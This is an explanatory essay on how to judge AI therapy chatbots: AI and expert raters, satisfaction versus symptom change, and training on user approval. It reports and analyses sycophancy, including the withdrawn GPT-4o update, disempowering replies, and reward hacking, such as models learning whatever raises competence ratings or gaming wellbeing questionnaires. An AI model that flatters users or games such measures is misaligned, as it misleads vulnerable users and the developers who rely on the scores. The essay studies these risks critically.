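Readers may also rate a reply lower because they think an AI wrote it. Lamm's clinicians weren't told who had written each reply, but they attributed 63% of the AI's replies and 21% of the therapist's to an AI. If that belief lowers a rating by half an SD, it lowered the AI's average rating by about 0.2 SD relative to the therapist's, which is more than the difference in overall quality. Readers who favor AI would shift the result in the other direction.

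Researchers can measure this effect directly by showing readers the same reply and telling some that a therapist wrote it and others that an AI did. We still couldn't infer how a client would react to the label from a reader's reaction to it. In the Stockholm trial, what researchers told people about the source of their feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms.

### When an AI does the rating

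Expert raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Mind Companion*. They took transcripts of 45 face-to-face sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a form of CBT, and selected 320 moments when the client showed strong emotion. Three models each wrote a reply for every moment. Another model, o3-mini, then scored these replies and the therapist's real one from 1 to 7.

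| Who wrote the replies | Average length in words | AI judge's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 30 | 4.67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33 | 6.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 6.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 6.53 |

Kamber and colleagues suspect that longer replies got better ratings. From their figures, though, length seems to explain only a small part of the judge's preference. GPT-4.1-mini's replies were hardly longer than the therapists' and still scored 1.56 points higher, while GPT-5.2 used 51 more words and gained only another 0.30 points. But the therapists' replies varied greatly in length, so many must have been very short.

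Judging sessions from transcripts is probably a bigger problem. A therapist in the room can nod, wait, or say half a sentence that the client finishes, and none of this looks impressive in a transcript. The models also had the therapist's earlier replies to work from, which Kamber and colleagues think inflated the models' scores.

Eleven mental health professionals, ten of them licensed, also preferred GPT-5.2's replies to the therapists', so the judge's preference wasn't just a bias toward AI text. They rated ten pairs of replies without knowing the source and gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 and the therapists 3.52. The judge's averages for the same pairs were higher, at 6.65 and 4.47.

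The researchers also report correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 between the judge's ratings and the experts'. These are less impressive if the researchers calculated them across all 20 replies, as seems likely. If the judge and the experts both ranked every AI reply above every human reply but agreed on nothing else, the rank correlation would still be 0.75. A judge like this could help confirm that experts prefer AI replies without being any help in finding the best of ten AI replies.

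There is also reason to doubt that the experts could recognize effective therapy from single replies. The transcripts were associated with a study in which the therapy had been highly effective, yet the experts judged only 38% of the therapists' replies to be consistent with ACT and gave the replies middling scores for understanding. Seven of the eleven experts had no more than a basic knowledge of ACT.

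Whole sessions are harder for an AI to judge. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 30 real sessions of CBT for people with serious mental illness, which supervisors had scored on 60 yes-or-no items. Two supervisors both scored ten of the sessions, and their agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.72, which is the average of its accuracy on items the therapist had passed and on items she had failed. Guessing would give 0.5. Larger models might do better.

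In a second set of 102 sessions, all by one therapist, the system could distinguish CBT from supportive conversation. This helps check which treatment a client received, but not necessarily how well it was delivered, because even a clumsy CBT session looks different from supportive conversation. The AI classifier in *Move by Move* agreed with five psychologists about which move a therapist was making as well as the psychologists agreed with one another. AI judges are probably good enough to describe sessions on a large scale, but if the experts they imitate are poor at identifying which sessions help, the judges will be too.

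AI judges also make it easy to train on the score. Pillai and colleagues mention developers who already use competence ratings as a reward when training therapy models. These models learn whatever raises their ratings, which may include real skill but also mistakes such as setting an agenda when a client has just started to cry. A high rating is therefore weaker evidence of competence for such a model than for a therapist who has never seen the scale.

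### Judging someone more skilled than the judge

Raters can often recognise skill they don't have. A music teacher can usually tell a great pianist from a good one. In therapy, the rater can also see how the client responds. If a guarded client reveals something he has never told anyone, the previous reply probably helped, even if the rater would never have thought of it.

Ratings work less well when the better choice looks like a mistake. A therapist might abandon the agenda because she has noticed that her client uses agendas to avoid talking about his brother. She will lose points for structure unless the rater notices this too. She may well be right, but the rater won't find out how the client was doing six months later. This will happen more often the further a provider's judgement is ahead of the rater's.

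Raters seem to disagree most about the moves that take the most judgement. In *Move by Move*, the psychologists' agreement was 0.71 on whether a therapist was asking for information, but 0.34 on whether she was challenging the client. Experts who agree so little on whether a challenge took place are unlikely to agree on whether it was exceptionally good.

Scores may also be too close to the top of the scale to show much improvement. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), two experts with psychiatric training rated 4,500 replies from nine models, all now old. The average safety score was 4.89 out of 5, with an SD of 0.41, so a perfect model could have beaten that average by only 0.27 SD. The CTRS leaves much more room, since human therapists average about 40 points out of 66. A provider who scored 60 would be far better than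 usual at what the scale's designers thought important in CBT.

### Do clients of better-rated therapists improve more?

Higher ratings don't reliably go with better outcomes. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) reviews 36 studies that compared outcomes with ratings of adherence (how far a therapist uses the prescribed methods) or competence (how skilfully she uses them). The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither was statistically significant. Webb and colleagues suggest that the two may play little role in whether symptoms change, but they warn that results varied a lot between studies.

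Later reviews are somewhat more favourable. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, reviewed 62 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcome, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.26. But they found it only in studies that ignored which clients shared a therapist, where chance differences between therapists can look like an effect of competence. They also cite a review of seven CBT studies that found a correlation of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression.

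A real link between ratings and outcomes might look weak for several reasons. Trials train and supervise their therapists until nearly all are competent, which leaves little variation to study. Some early studies used crude measures, such as counting how often a therapist interpreted the client's feelings. Disagreement between raters also weakens the observed correlation. With a reliability of 0.61 for the ratings and 0.84 for the outcome questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.10 would appear as 0.07, and one of 0.24 would appear as 0.17. More specific scales may help. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* used 16 items about the components of that treatment, and its raters agreed well, with an ICC of 0.81.

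Other problems could make the link between competence and outcome look stronger than it is. A motivated client who does her homework makes her therapist look skilful and would probably have improved anyway. In the review by Webb and colleagues, the link was weaker in studies that took the therapeutic alliance into account.

These correlations give a rough idea of how much a high rating matters. The table uses the 1.9 SD lead from the Limbic calculation and makes three assumptions that all favour the AI: that the lead is in competence, that the correlations are entirely causal, and that the relationship stays linear beyond the range of human scores.

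| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Expected lead in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, all therapies | 0.07 | 0.13 SD |
| Power and colleagues, studies that ignored shared therapists | 0.17 | 0.32 SD |
| Seven CBT studies, all outcomes | 0.24 | 0.46 SD |
| Seven CBT studies, depression | 0.38 | 0.72 SD |

If 100 therapists are ranked on 30 clients each, the top-ranked therapist should be about 0.44 SD better than average. An AI that clinicians rate far above the human average could therefore be well ahead of or well behind that therapist, depending on which review is right.

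Bergvall and colleagues tested whether therapists rated as more competent had patients who improved more, at two ordinary psychiatric clinics in Stockholm. Each of 29 therapists had a 45-minute session with an actor playing a patient with panic attacks and depression, and experts rated the therapist's competence on the CTS-R. The average score was 40.5 out of 72, and 22 therapists passed the threshold of 36. The clinics' real patients improved a great deal during treatment, with before-and-after effect sizes of 0.80 to 1.36, but their improvement was not associated with their therapists' competence scores.

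This is weak evidence that competence makes no difference. Only 23 of the therapists treated patients in the study, and they treated 85 in total. Even with a different therapist for each patient, the study would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17. The study does show how a clinic can have competent therapists and improving patients without the competence scores helping to predict which patients will improve most.

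### A test that did predict outcomes

Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009), in *Therapist Effects*, gave therapists what they called the facilitative interpersonal skills test. The researchers took eight short scenes from recordings of difficult therapy sessions and had actors re-enact them on video. One client is angry and tells the therapist she can't help, one hardly speaks, one defers to the therapist on everything, and one implies that nobody is worthy of him. At set points in each video, therapists responded aloud as if the client were in front of them. Two clinicians who knew nothing about the therapists' results then rated recordings of these responses for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and hopefulness.

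Twenty-five therapists at a university counselling centre took the test. They had seen 1,141 clients, who filled in the OQ-45 before every session and improved by about one point per session on average. Clients of therapists with higher test scores improved faster, with a correlation of 0.47. The therapists' theoretical orientation and their own ratings of their social skills did not predict their clients' progress.

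The estimate leaves out one therapist whose clients improved far more slowly than anyone else's, and with 24 therapists the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. About 77% of the outcome data came from before the therapists took the test, so success with clients may have made some of them more confident and persuasive.

An earlier experiment by Anderson's group makes that explanation less likely. The researchers tested doctoral students from psychology and from unrelated subjects such as biology and history, then had the high and low scorers see clients for seven sessions. Clients of the high scorers had better outcomes at the end and three months later.

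The 0.47 can't be compared directly with the much smaller competence correlations, because it compares therapists' averages, whereas most of the competence studies compare individual clients. If therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes, a correlation of 0.47 between therapists amounts to only about 0.1 between clients. But the correlation between therapists is the relevant one for choosing a provider, because a benchmark has to rank providers correctly and doesn't need to predict each client's outcome.

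The test also has practical advantages as a model for an AI benchmark. Every provider faces the same clients, so nobody gains from an easy caseload, and the clients are difficult enough to reveal differences. The best therapist scored 36.8 out of a possible 50, which leaves room to measure better performance. A perfect 50 would be about 4.5 SD above the average therapist. If an AI achieved that and the relationship between scores and client outcomes stayed linear, its clients would do about 0.47 SD better than average. That would put it roughly level with the best therapist anyone could identify from records of 30 clients. Nobody has data on scores that high, though, and the relationship might flatten well before 50.

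The relationship might also not hold for AI. A therapist who handles eight hard moments well probably has abilities that help her through the rest of the treatment, but a language model could produce eight superb replies and then spend a whole session asking questions, as the models in *Move by Move* did. To find out, researchers would have to give the test to many AI systems and compare the scores with the outcomes of each system's clients. If the true correlation were again 0.47, they would need about 33 systems for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 45 clients per system, as in the counselling centre, that comes to about 1,500 people. The researchers would also have to keep the videos secret, and repeat the study once developers began training their models to do well on the test.

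## When user satisfaction and wellbeing come apart

Expert raters are scarce, but any user can rate a chatbot's reply with one tap. Developers therefore know far more about whether people like their chatbots than about whether the chatbots help them. User ratings would be a good proxy for outcomes if the people who were most satisfied also benefited most. Mental health services have collected satisfaction scores for decades, so some of the best evidence on whether this is true predates chatbots.

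### Satisfaction and symptom change

Many clinics use the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire (CSQ-8). *Relationship between satisfaction with mental health services, personal recovery* lists its eight questions, including "Did you get the kind of service that you wanted?" and one about whether the client would come back. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so the total ranges from 8 to 32.

*A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8* (Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues, 2022) examined how satisfaction related to changes in anxiety and depression among outpatients at a clinic in Trondheim. More satisfied patients tended to have improved more, with a correlation of about 0.36. With a correlation of that size, about 62% of the more satisfied half of patients would also be in the half that improved more, compared with 50% if satisfaction and improvement were unrelated.

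The true link could be stronger, because the symptom questionnaire had only four items and the study left out patients who never returned the final forms. Many of those patients may have been both unhappy with their treatment and no better. The link could also be weaker, because patients answered both questionnaires at the end of treatment, and anyone in a good mood that day may have given more positive answers on both.

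Satisfaction scores also bunch near the top. The most common score in Trondheim was the maximum, 32. 87% of patients there chose one of the two best answers when asked whether they would recommend the service to a friend, but only 64% did so when asked whether it had met their needs. *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)* reports an average of 27.5 among Syrian users of mental health and psychosocial services. Users who had attended more sessions gave higher scores, perhaps partly because dissatisfied people don't come back.

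So even a large lead in satisfaction would imply only a limited lead in outcomes. The average score in Trondheim was 23.7, with an SD of 6.1, so an AI that got the maximum score of 32 from every client would be about 1.4 SD above average. If the whole correlation were causal and also applied to AI, those clients' outcomes would be about 0.49 SD better. That is only slightly more than the 0.44 SD expected of the best therapist who could be identified from records of 30 clients per therapist.

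### Help that people remember fondly

People can also be satisfied with help that does nothing for them, or that makes things worse. The best-known example is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the 1930s. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked. Staff recruited boys from working-class areas, about half of whom seemed likely to become delinquent, and matched them in pairs by health, temperament, family and other traits. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor and which got nothing. For an average of five and a half years, counsellors visited their boys about twice a month, took them on trips, tutored them, encouraged them to go to summer camp and advised their families.

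Joan McCord traced the men about 30 years after the programme ended. In her 1978 report, about two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them. But the treated men were more likely than the untreated men to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have died before 35.

The evidence of harm is weaker than is usually claimed. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so a few of the differences may be due to chance. Welsh and colleagues followed up the 253 pairs after 72 years and found no significant difference in deaths. The treated men were 1.05 times as likely to have died, with a plausible range of 0.99 to 1.11. That follow-up covered only deaths, so we can't use it to check whether the differences in crime and drinking were real. But researchers had also checked in 1948 and 1956 whether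 the treated boys committed less crime, and found no effect. Even if the programme was harmless, most of the men said it had helped them, though nobody could detect a benefit.

They were probably sincere. A man of 47 who remembers his counsellor taking him to camp can't know how his life would have gone without the counsellor. He may also have valued the friendship for its own sake, in which case he was right to be grateful for it, whatever its effect on his criminal record.

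Single-session debriefing after trauma is a similar case. Soon after an accident or disaster, a facilitator takes survivors through what happened, how they felt and what reactions to expect. People often say afterwards that it helped. Jonathan Bisson and colleagues tested debriefing in a 1997 trial with burn patients. Thirteen months later, 26% of those who had been debriefed had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of those who had not. The debriefed patients had worse burns and more distress at the start, which may explain some of the gap. Still, later trials have given little reason to think that a single session prevents the disorder. Most survivors recover within months anyway, so those who had a session can easily credit it for their recovery.

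### Replies that take the user's side

A chatbot can please people by agreeing with them. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or benefit to the user. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which advice from several language models was more sycophantic than crowdsourced human advice. In follow-up experiments, sycophantic advice affected how people felt about their relationships.

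*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers notice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other models then scored the replies for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation), and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of what happened and who was to blame).

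Suppose a man writes to a model that his sister skipped his birthday because she has never respected him. A soothing reply might be "It hurts to be left out." A reframing reply might be "What else was going on in her life that week?" An endorsing reply would be "You're right, she doesn't respect you," even though his message is the model's only information about her.

| Instruction | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing | Helpfulness rating by lay readers (0–4) |
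|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Close friend | +0.35 SD | −0.08 SD | +0.21 SD | 2.87 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 SD | +0.22 SD | −0.10 SD | 2.78 |

The first three columns of numbers give the change compared with no instructions. The "friend" endorsed more and the "therapist" less, but 94 American adults who read a sample of the replies found them about equally helpful.

The researchers also asked these readers to look for each behaviour directly. The readers often missed endorsement but rarely reported it where there was none. Two raters with clinical training had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and most lay readers spotted it in 18 of them (60%). When both trained raters said there was no endorsement, the lay readers agreed 86% of the time.

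With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The readers caught 67% of the reframing, so endorsement may not be unusually hard to spot. The trained raters also had trouble with endorsement. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Endorsement can also be the right response. If a woman's partner has been reading her messages and hiding her keys, a reply that takes her side is better than one that carefully considers his point of view.

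Chi and colleagues didn't measure how any reply affected the person who wrote the post, and the readers were rating answers to somebody else's problem. The man with the absent sister might like the endorsing reply much more than a stranger would. But the study does show that replies can be rated equally helpful while treating the user's beliefs quite differently.

### Advice without a lasting benefit

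Researchers have to follow users over time to find out whether liking an AI goes with benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite, which followed users for two to three weeks. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most talked about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies.

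About 76% of the people who discussed a problem said at follow-up that they had taken the advice, including 62% even of those with the most serious problems. But the people who discussed a problem had no better wellbeing than those who had chatted about hobbies. The difference on a combined score from ten questionnaires was −0.02, with a plausible range of −0.07 to 0.04. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group.

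The participants' own ratings would have given a different impression. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it rated it about one point higher, out of five, than those who hadn't. The difference was the same among people who had been given tips about their hobbies. Perhaps doing something new is good for people whatever it is, or perhaps people who follow advice are more inclined to report that things are going well.

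The trial doesn't show that AI support is useless. Wellbeing in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, but both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either would have done without one. The participants were a cross-section of the public, not people in treatment, and a single 20-minute session with an excellent therapist might not have changed their wellbeing weeks later either. Some of the researchers also had ties to Limbic, which might benefit if general chatbots looked weak.

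Shorter studies have had more positive results. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people were happier just after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal about the same topics. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a companion chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, and the analysis covered only people who completed all seven days. These results don't conflict with Luettgau and colleagues' findings, because a conversation can improve someone's mood for an evening without having any effect two weeks later.

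In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. With about 327 people in each text or voice group, the trial could reliably have detected differences of about 0.22 SD, so large effects are unlikely.

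People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, but lonely people also have more reason to talk to a chatbot, and the trial can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether moderate use helps or harms. The result is still a reason not to treat hours of use as a sign of benefit.

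### What users approve of in real conversations

Those studies recruited volunteers and told them what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. So that they didn't have to read the conversations, the researchers used a model to sort them by "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead the user to believe something false, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

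In some of these conversations, users asked whether they were in the wrong and the AI declared their partner toxic or narcissistic. In others, the AI wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were much higher when people talked about their relationships. Users who seemed strongly attached to the AI most often treated it as a substitute therapist.

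The researchers then looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true in every subject area, so the higher share wasn't only because people rate personal conversations more generously than, say, coding sessions.

The ratings did reflect some kinds of harm. When a user had sent a message the AI wrote and regretted it ("I should have listened to my own intuition"), the conversation was much less likely than average to get a thumbs-up. But when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, a thumbs-up was more likely than average. This makes sense because users can only report harm they have noticed, and someone who holds a false belief doesn't know it is false and may see it as an insight.

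Only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. We also don't know whether the same people would have rated a more careful reply even higher. Still, if users had strongly disliked this kind of conversation, it should have shown up in half a million ratings.

### How training on approval works

Approval matters more once developers train on it, because the model then changes to get more of it. The usual method has three stages.

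First, people compare replies or rate them one at a time. Next, developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict those judgements, so that they don't need a person to read every reply. It gives each reply a score, *R*. In a common version, the predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*R*_A − *R*_B)).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Finally, the chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. None of these steps involves checking how the user is doing a month later.

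A simple formula shows how much this can help. Measure approval and benefit in SDs from the average reply, and let *r* be the correlation between them. The straight line that best predicts benefit from approval has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of approval. In these units, the covariance is *r* and the variance is 1, so the slope is *r*. Replies that are *z* SD above average on approval will therefore be, on average,

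*r* × *z*

SD above average on benefit.

Suppose developers generate 32 replies to each message and keep the one with the highest approval. Its approval will typically be about 2.07 SD above average. If approval correlated with benefit at *r* = 0.36, as satisfaction did with improvement in Trondheim, the reply's expected benefit would be about 0.74 SD above average. This estimate is only illustrative, because the Trondheim correlation is across patients, not replies. Even 0.74 SD may be a tiny benefit, since the SD measures how much benefit varies between possible replies to one message. In practice the gain will be smaller, because reward models predict approval imperfectly.

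Training a model on user approval may not help people, even if approval and wellbeing are weakly correlated. The correlation comes from replies the model wrote before this training, and it may not hold for the new kinds of replies that training produces. If it did hold, training on approval would be a slow but safe way to help people.

In a hypothetical example, approval of a reply depends on how much it helps and how much it flatters. Each point of help adds one point of approval and one point of benefit. Each point of flattery also adds one point of approval, but takes away half a point of benefit. Among the model's original replies, help has an SD of 1 and flattery has an SD of 0.5. Approval and benefit then have a correlation of 0.76, far higher than the one in Trondheim. But the model can only raise help by, say, 1.5 points above where it started, and there is hardly any limit to how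 much it can flatter.

| Stage of training | Help | Flattery | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Late | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Very late | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

Approval rises at every stage, while benefit rises at first, then falls, and ends up lower than before training. In the late stage, someone who relied on the original correlation would have predicted a gain in benefit of about 3.2 points, and the approval data would not have shown that the real gain was zero.

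Real training has safeguards that this example leaves out. Sharma and colleagues tested one of them, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to replies that were honest and harmless as well as helpful. For each of 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, they used the model to pick the highest-scoring reply from up to 32. This made little difference to how common disempowering replies were. So the preference model didn't cause the reversal in the table, but it didn't protect users either, and it sometimes gave its highest score to a disempowering reply when a better one was available.

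### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and the use of more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

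Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which was designed to track sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

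OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's instructions that night. It restored the previous version over the next day or so. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is the closest thing to a real example of the late stages in the table, but several things changed at once, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Nobody measured whether users' wellbeing suffered. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI thinks the data is often useful.

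The quick withdrawal is mildly reassuring, since the problem became obvious within a weekend. But this version was sycophantic enough for people to notice. A model that sided with the user slightly more often in family arguments might please just as many people in an A/B test without anybody complaining.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let some users try models early, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even if users seem happy. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI said the new model gave sycophantic replies to under 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. Many people missed the old model, and OpenAI brought it back for paying users within days.

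Flattery may explain only part of their preference. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI advice with the most popular answers on Reddit and ranked the AI's higher overall. They also ranked GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. A warmer model may be more pleasant but also more likely to agree with people, and it isn't obvious how much warmth a developer should give up to reduce the agreement.

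Sharma and colleagues report that developers now also train models on examples generated from written principles for how a model should behave, but that human feedback is still central. Chi and colleagues' AI judges still found endorsement in 19% to 40% of GPT-5.6's replies, depending on the type, though some of those users will have deserved the support.

### In defence of asking users

Satisfaction matters partly because people don't benefit from treatment they abandon. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which dissatisfied clients were more likely to drop out. A therapy that works very well for the 30% of clients who can tolerate it may do less good overall than a gentler one that nearly everyone finishes.

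This argument works better for a course of therapy than for a chatbot. A client who stays for all 12 sessions completes the treatment and then leaves. A chatbot has no last session, so a user who is still using it after two years may be benefiting steadily or may be unable to manage without it.

A stronger argument is that users know things questionnaires don't measure. A widow who wants company on the evening after the funeral doesn't need her PHQ-9 depression score to fall. If she says the conversation was what she needed, it is hard to see what evidence a researcher could use to overrule her. For this kind of support, her satisfaction that evening is very close to being the outcome. Pedersen and colleagues make a similar point about palliative care and chronic illness, where good care may not change symptoms much.

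A confident tone doesn't always persuade users, either. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people mostly rejected an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified.

Ratings are also quick. A trial may take two years to show that a chatbot handles grief badly, while a burst of thumbs-down ratings can show it in an afternoon. Low ratings are probably more informative than high ones. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the users who regretted sending the AI's messages rated those conversations poorly. A service could reasonably investigate every cluster of complaints without counting praise as evidence of recovery.

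We can't verify superhuman therapy by measuring user satisfaction, because an AI that scores higher than the best therapists may be helping people more or may just be disagreeing with them less.

### Better things to reward

One remedy is to ask users how satisfied they are later. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should filter out flattery that people tire of. But satisfaction can still mislead after a long delay, since the Cambridge-Somerville men were still pleased after 30 years. It would be better to measure outcomes later, for example with a depression questionnaire after two months.

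Final wellbeing scores are much harder to train on. A user might receive 500 replies before she fills in the form, and the developer can't tell from a single score which of them helped. Averages over many users would be more useful. If a developer randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a model, it would need about 6,300 final scores per version to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 SD. That is too many for most clinics but not for a company with millions of users. Getting those people to answer would be the bigger difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, but they recruited from a research panel, and few apps would keep nearly as many.

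An outcome score, like user approval, can stop reflecting wellbeing if developers train on it for long enough. A model could lower people's PHQ-9 scores by teaching them to describe their lives more cheerfully, or by encouraging those who are doing badly to skip the form. Developers could guard against this by checking the results on a measure not used in training, such as interviews by clinicians or days off work.

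Expert rubrics are faster. In Chi and colleagues' study, each AI judge's scores for endorsement agreed fairly well with the average of the two trained raters (0.63 and 0.65), so developers could screen huge numbers of replies cheaply. Even telling a model to answer as a therapist reduced endorsement a little and made the replies more soothing. Rubrics are good for catching faults that experts have already described, but less useful for finding therapy better than experts know how to give, especially since experts' competence ratings predict outcomes only weakly. A model penalized for every endorsement might also learn to question people who are right that they were mistreated.

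The most appealing idea is to reward an AI when its users need it less, because this directly counters the incentive to keep them talking. Therapists who charge by the session also have that incentive, but a therapist with a waiting list can replace a client who gets better. A company that sells subscriptions mostly loses money when people leave.

People also leave when they are disappointed. Suppose 40 of every 100 users of one chatbot recover and stop using it. Of every 100 users of a second chatbot, 60 stop using it, but only 20 of them have recovered and the other 40 have given up. A reward for departures would favour the second chatbot, though it helped half as many people. A developer could even raise a chatbot's score by making it colder.

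Researchers would therefore have to follow people after they leave and count only those who are still well as successes. Some people will keep needing help, as they might keep needing insulin, and researchers shouldn't mark an AI down for continuing to provide it. For these users, a fairer test of dependence would be how they cope when the service is down for a week.

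## What records of large numbers of users can show

A popular chatbot might talk to 20,000 people in an hour, while a therapist who takes on 50 new clients a year would need 400 years to see that many. If the chatbot's developer could also find out how those people were doing two months later, it could measure much smaller differences in outcomes than any clinic can detect between its therapists.

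### Comparing versions of a model

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of a model and gets final questionnaires from 20,000 people on each. The typical chance error in *d*, the difference between the versions, is 0.01 SD, and the developer has an 80% chance of detecting a difference 2.8 times as large, or about 0.03 SD. On the PHQ-9, with an SD of 6, that is less than 0.2 points. No user would notice it, but if about half of users recover with the worse version, the better one would add about 12,000 recoveries per million users.

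Developers can also study small groups separately. If 2% of a million users are recently bereaved, each version would have 10,000 bereaved users, enough to detect a difference of 0.04 SD within that group.

None of this shows how either version compares with a therapist. If a developer improves its model by 0.03 SD ten times, the latest version is 0.3 SD better than the first. But if the first was 0.5 SD worse than the average therapist, the latest is still 0.2 SD worse. Someone has to compare at least one version with therapists in a trial, and the uncertainty of that trial carries over to every later version. In the Stockholm feedback trial, the standard error was 0.22 SD, and more data on later versions would not reduce it.

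### Scores from every session

Data on human therapists for such a comparison could come from routine outcome monitoring, in which a service has all its clients fill in questionnaires as part of ordinary care. NHS Talking Therapies does this at every session. NHS Digital's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026* (2026) defines three measures of success. Clients have recovered if they were clinical cases at the start of treatment and no longer are at the end. They have reliably improved if their scores improved by more than measurement error would explain, whether or not they are still clinical cases. They have reliably recovered if they meet both criteria.

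A clinical case is usually someone who scores at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7, so a client whose depression lifts but who still scores 9 for anxiety has not recovered. In March 2026, 57,590 referrals finished a course of treatment, and 68.7% of them showed reliable improvement. Of the 55,142 that started as clinical cases, 51.2% recovered and 48.4% reliably recovered.

These rates leave out everyone who didn't finish a course. In 2024–25, NHS Digital counted 1.21 million referrals that started using the service and 670,419 that completed a course. *Ensuring that the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) programme*, a critical commentary, argues that people who complete treatment are atypical, so their results are a poor guide to the service as a whole. But a course counts as completed after only two sessions, and some people who come only once haven't given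 up. *Improving access to psychological therapy*, an evaluation of the programme's two pilot sites, reports that 571 patients in Doncaster came only once. For 44% of them, the patient and the service had agreed that no further treatment was needed there, while 34% dropped out without explanation.

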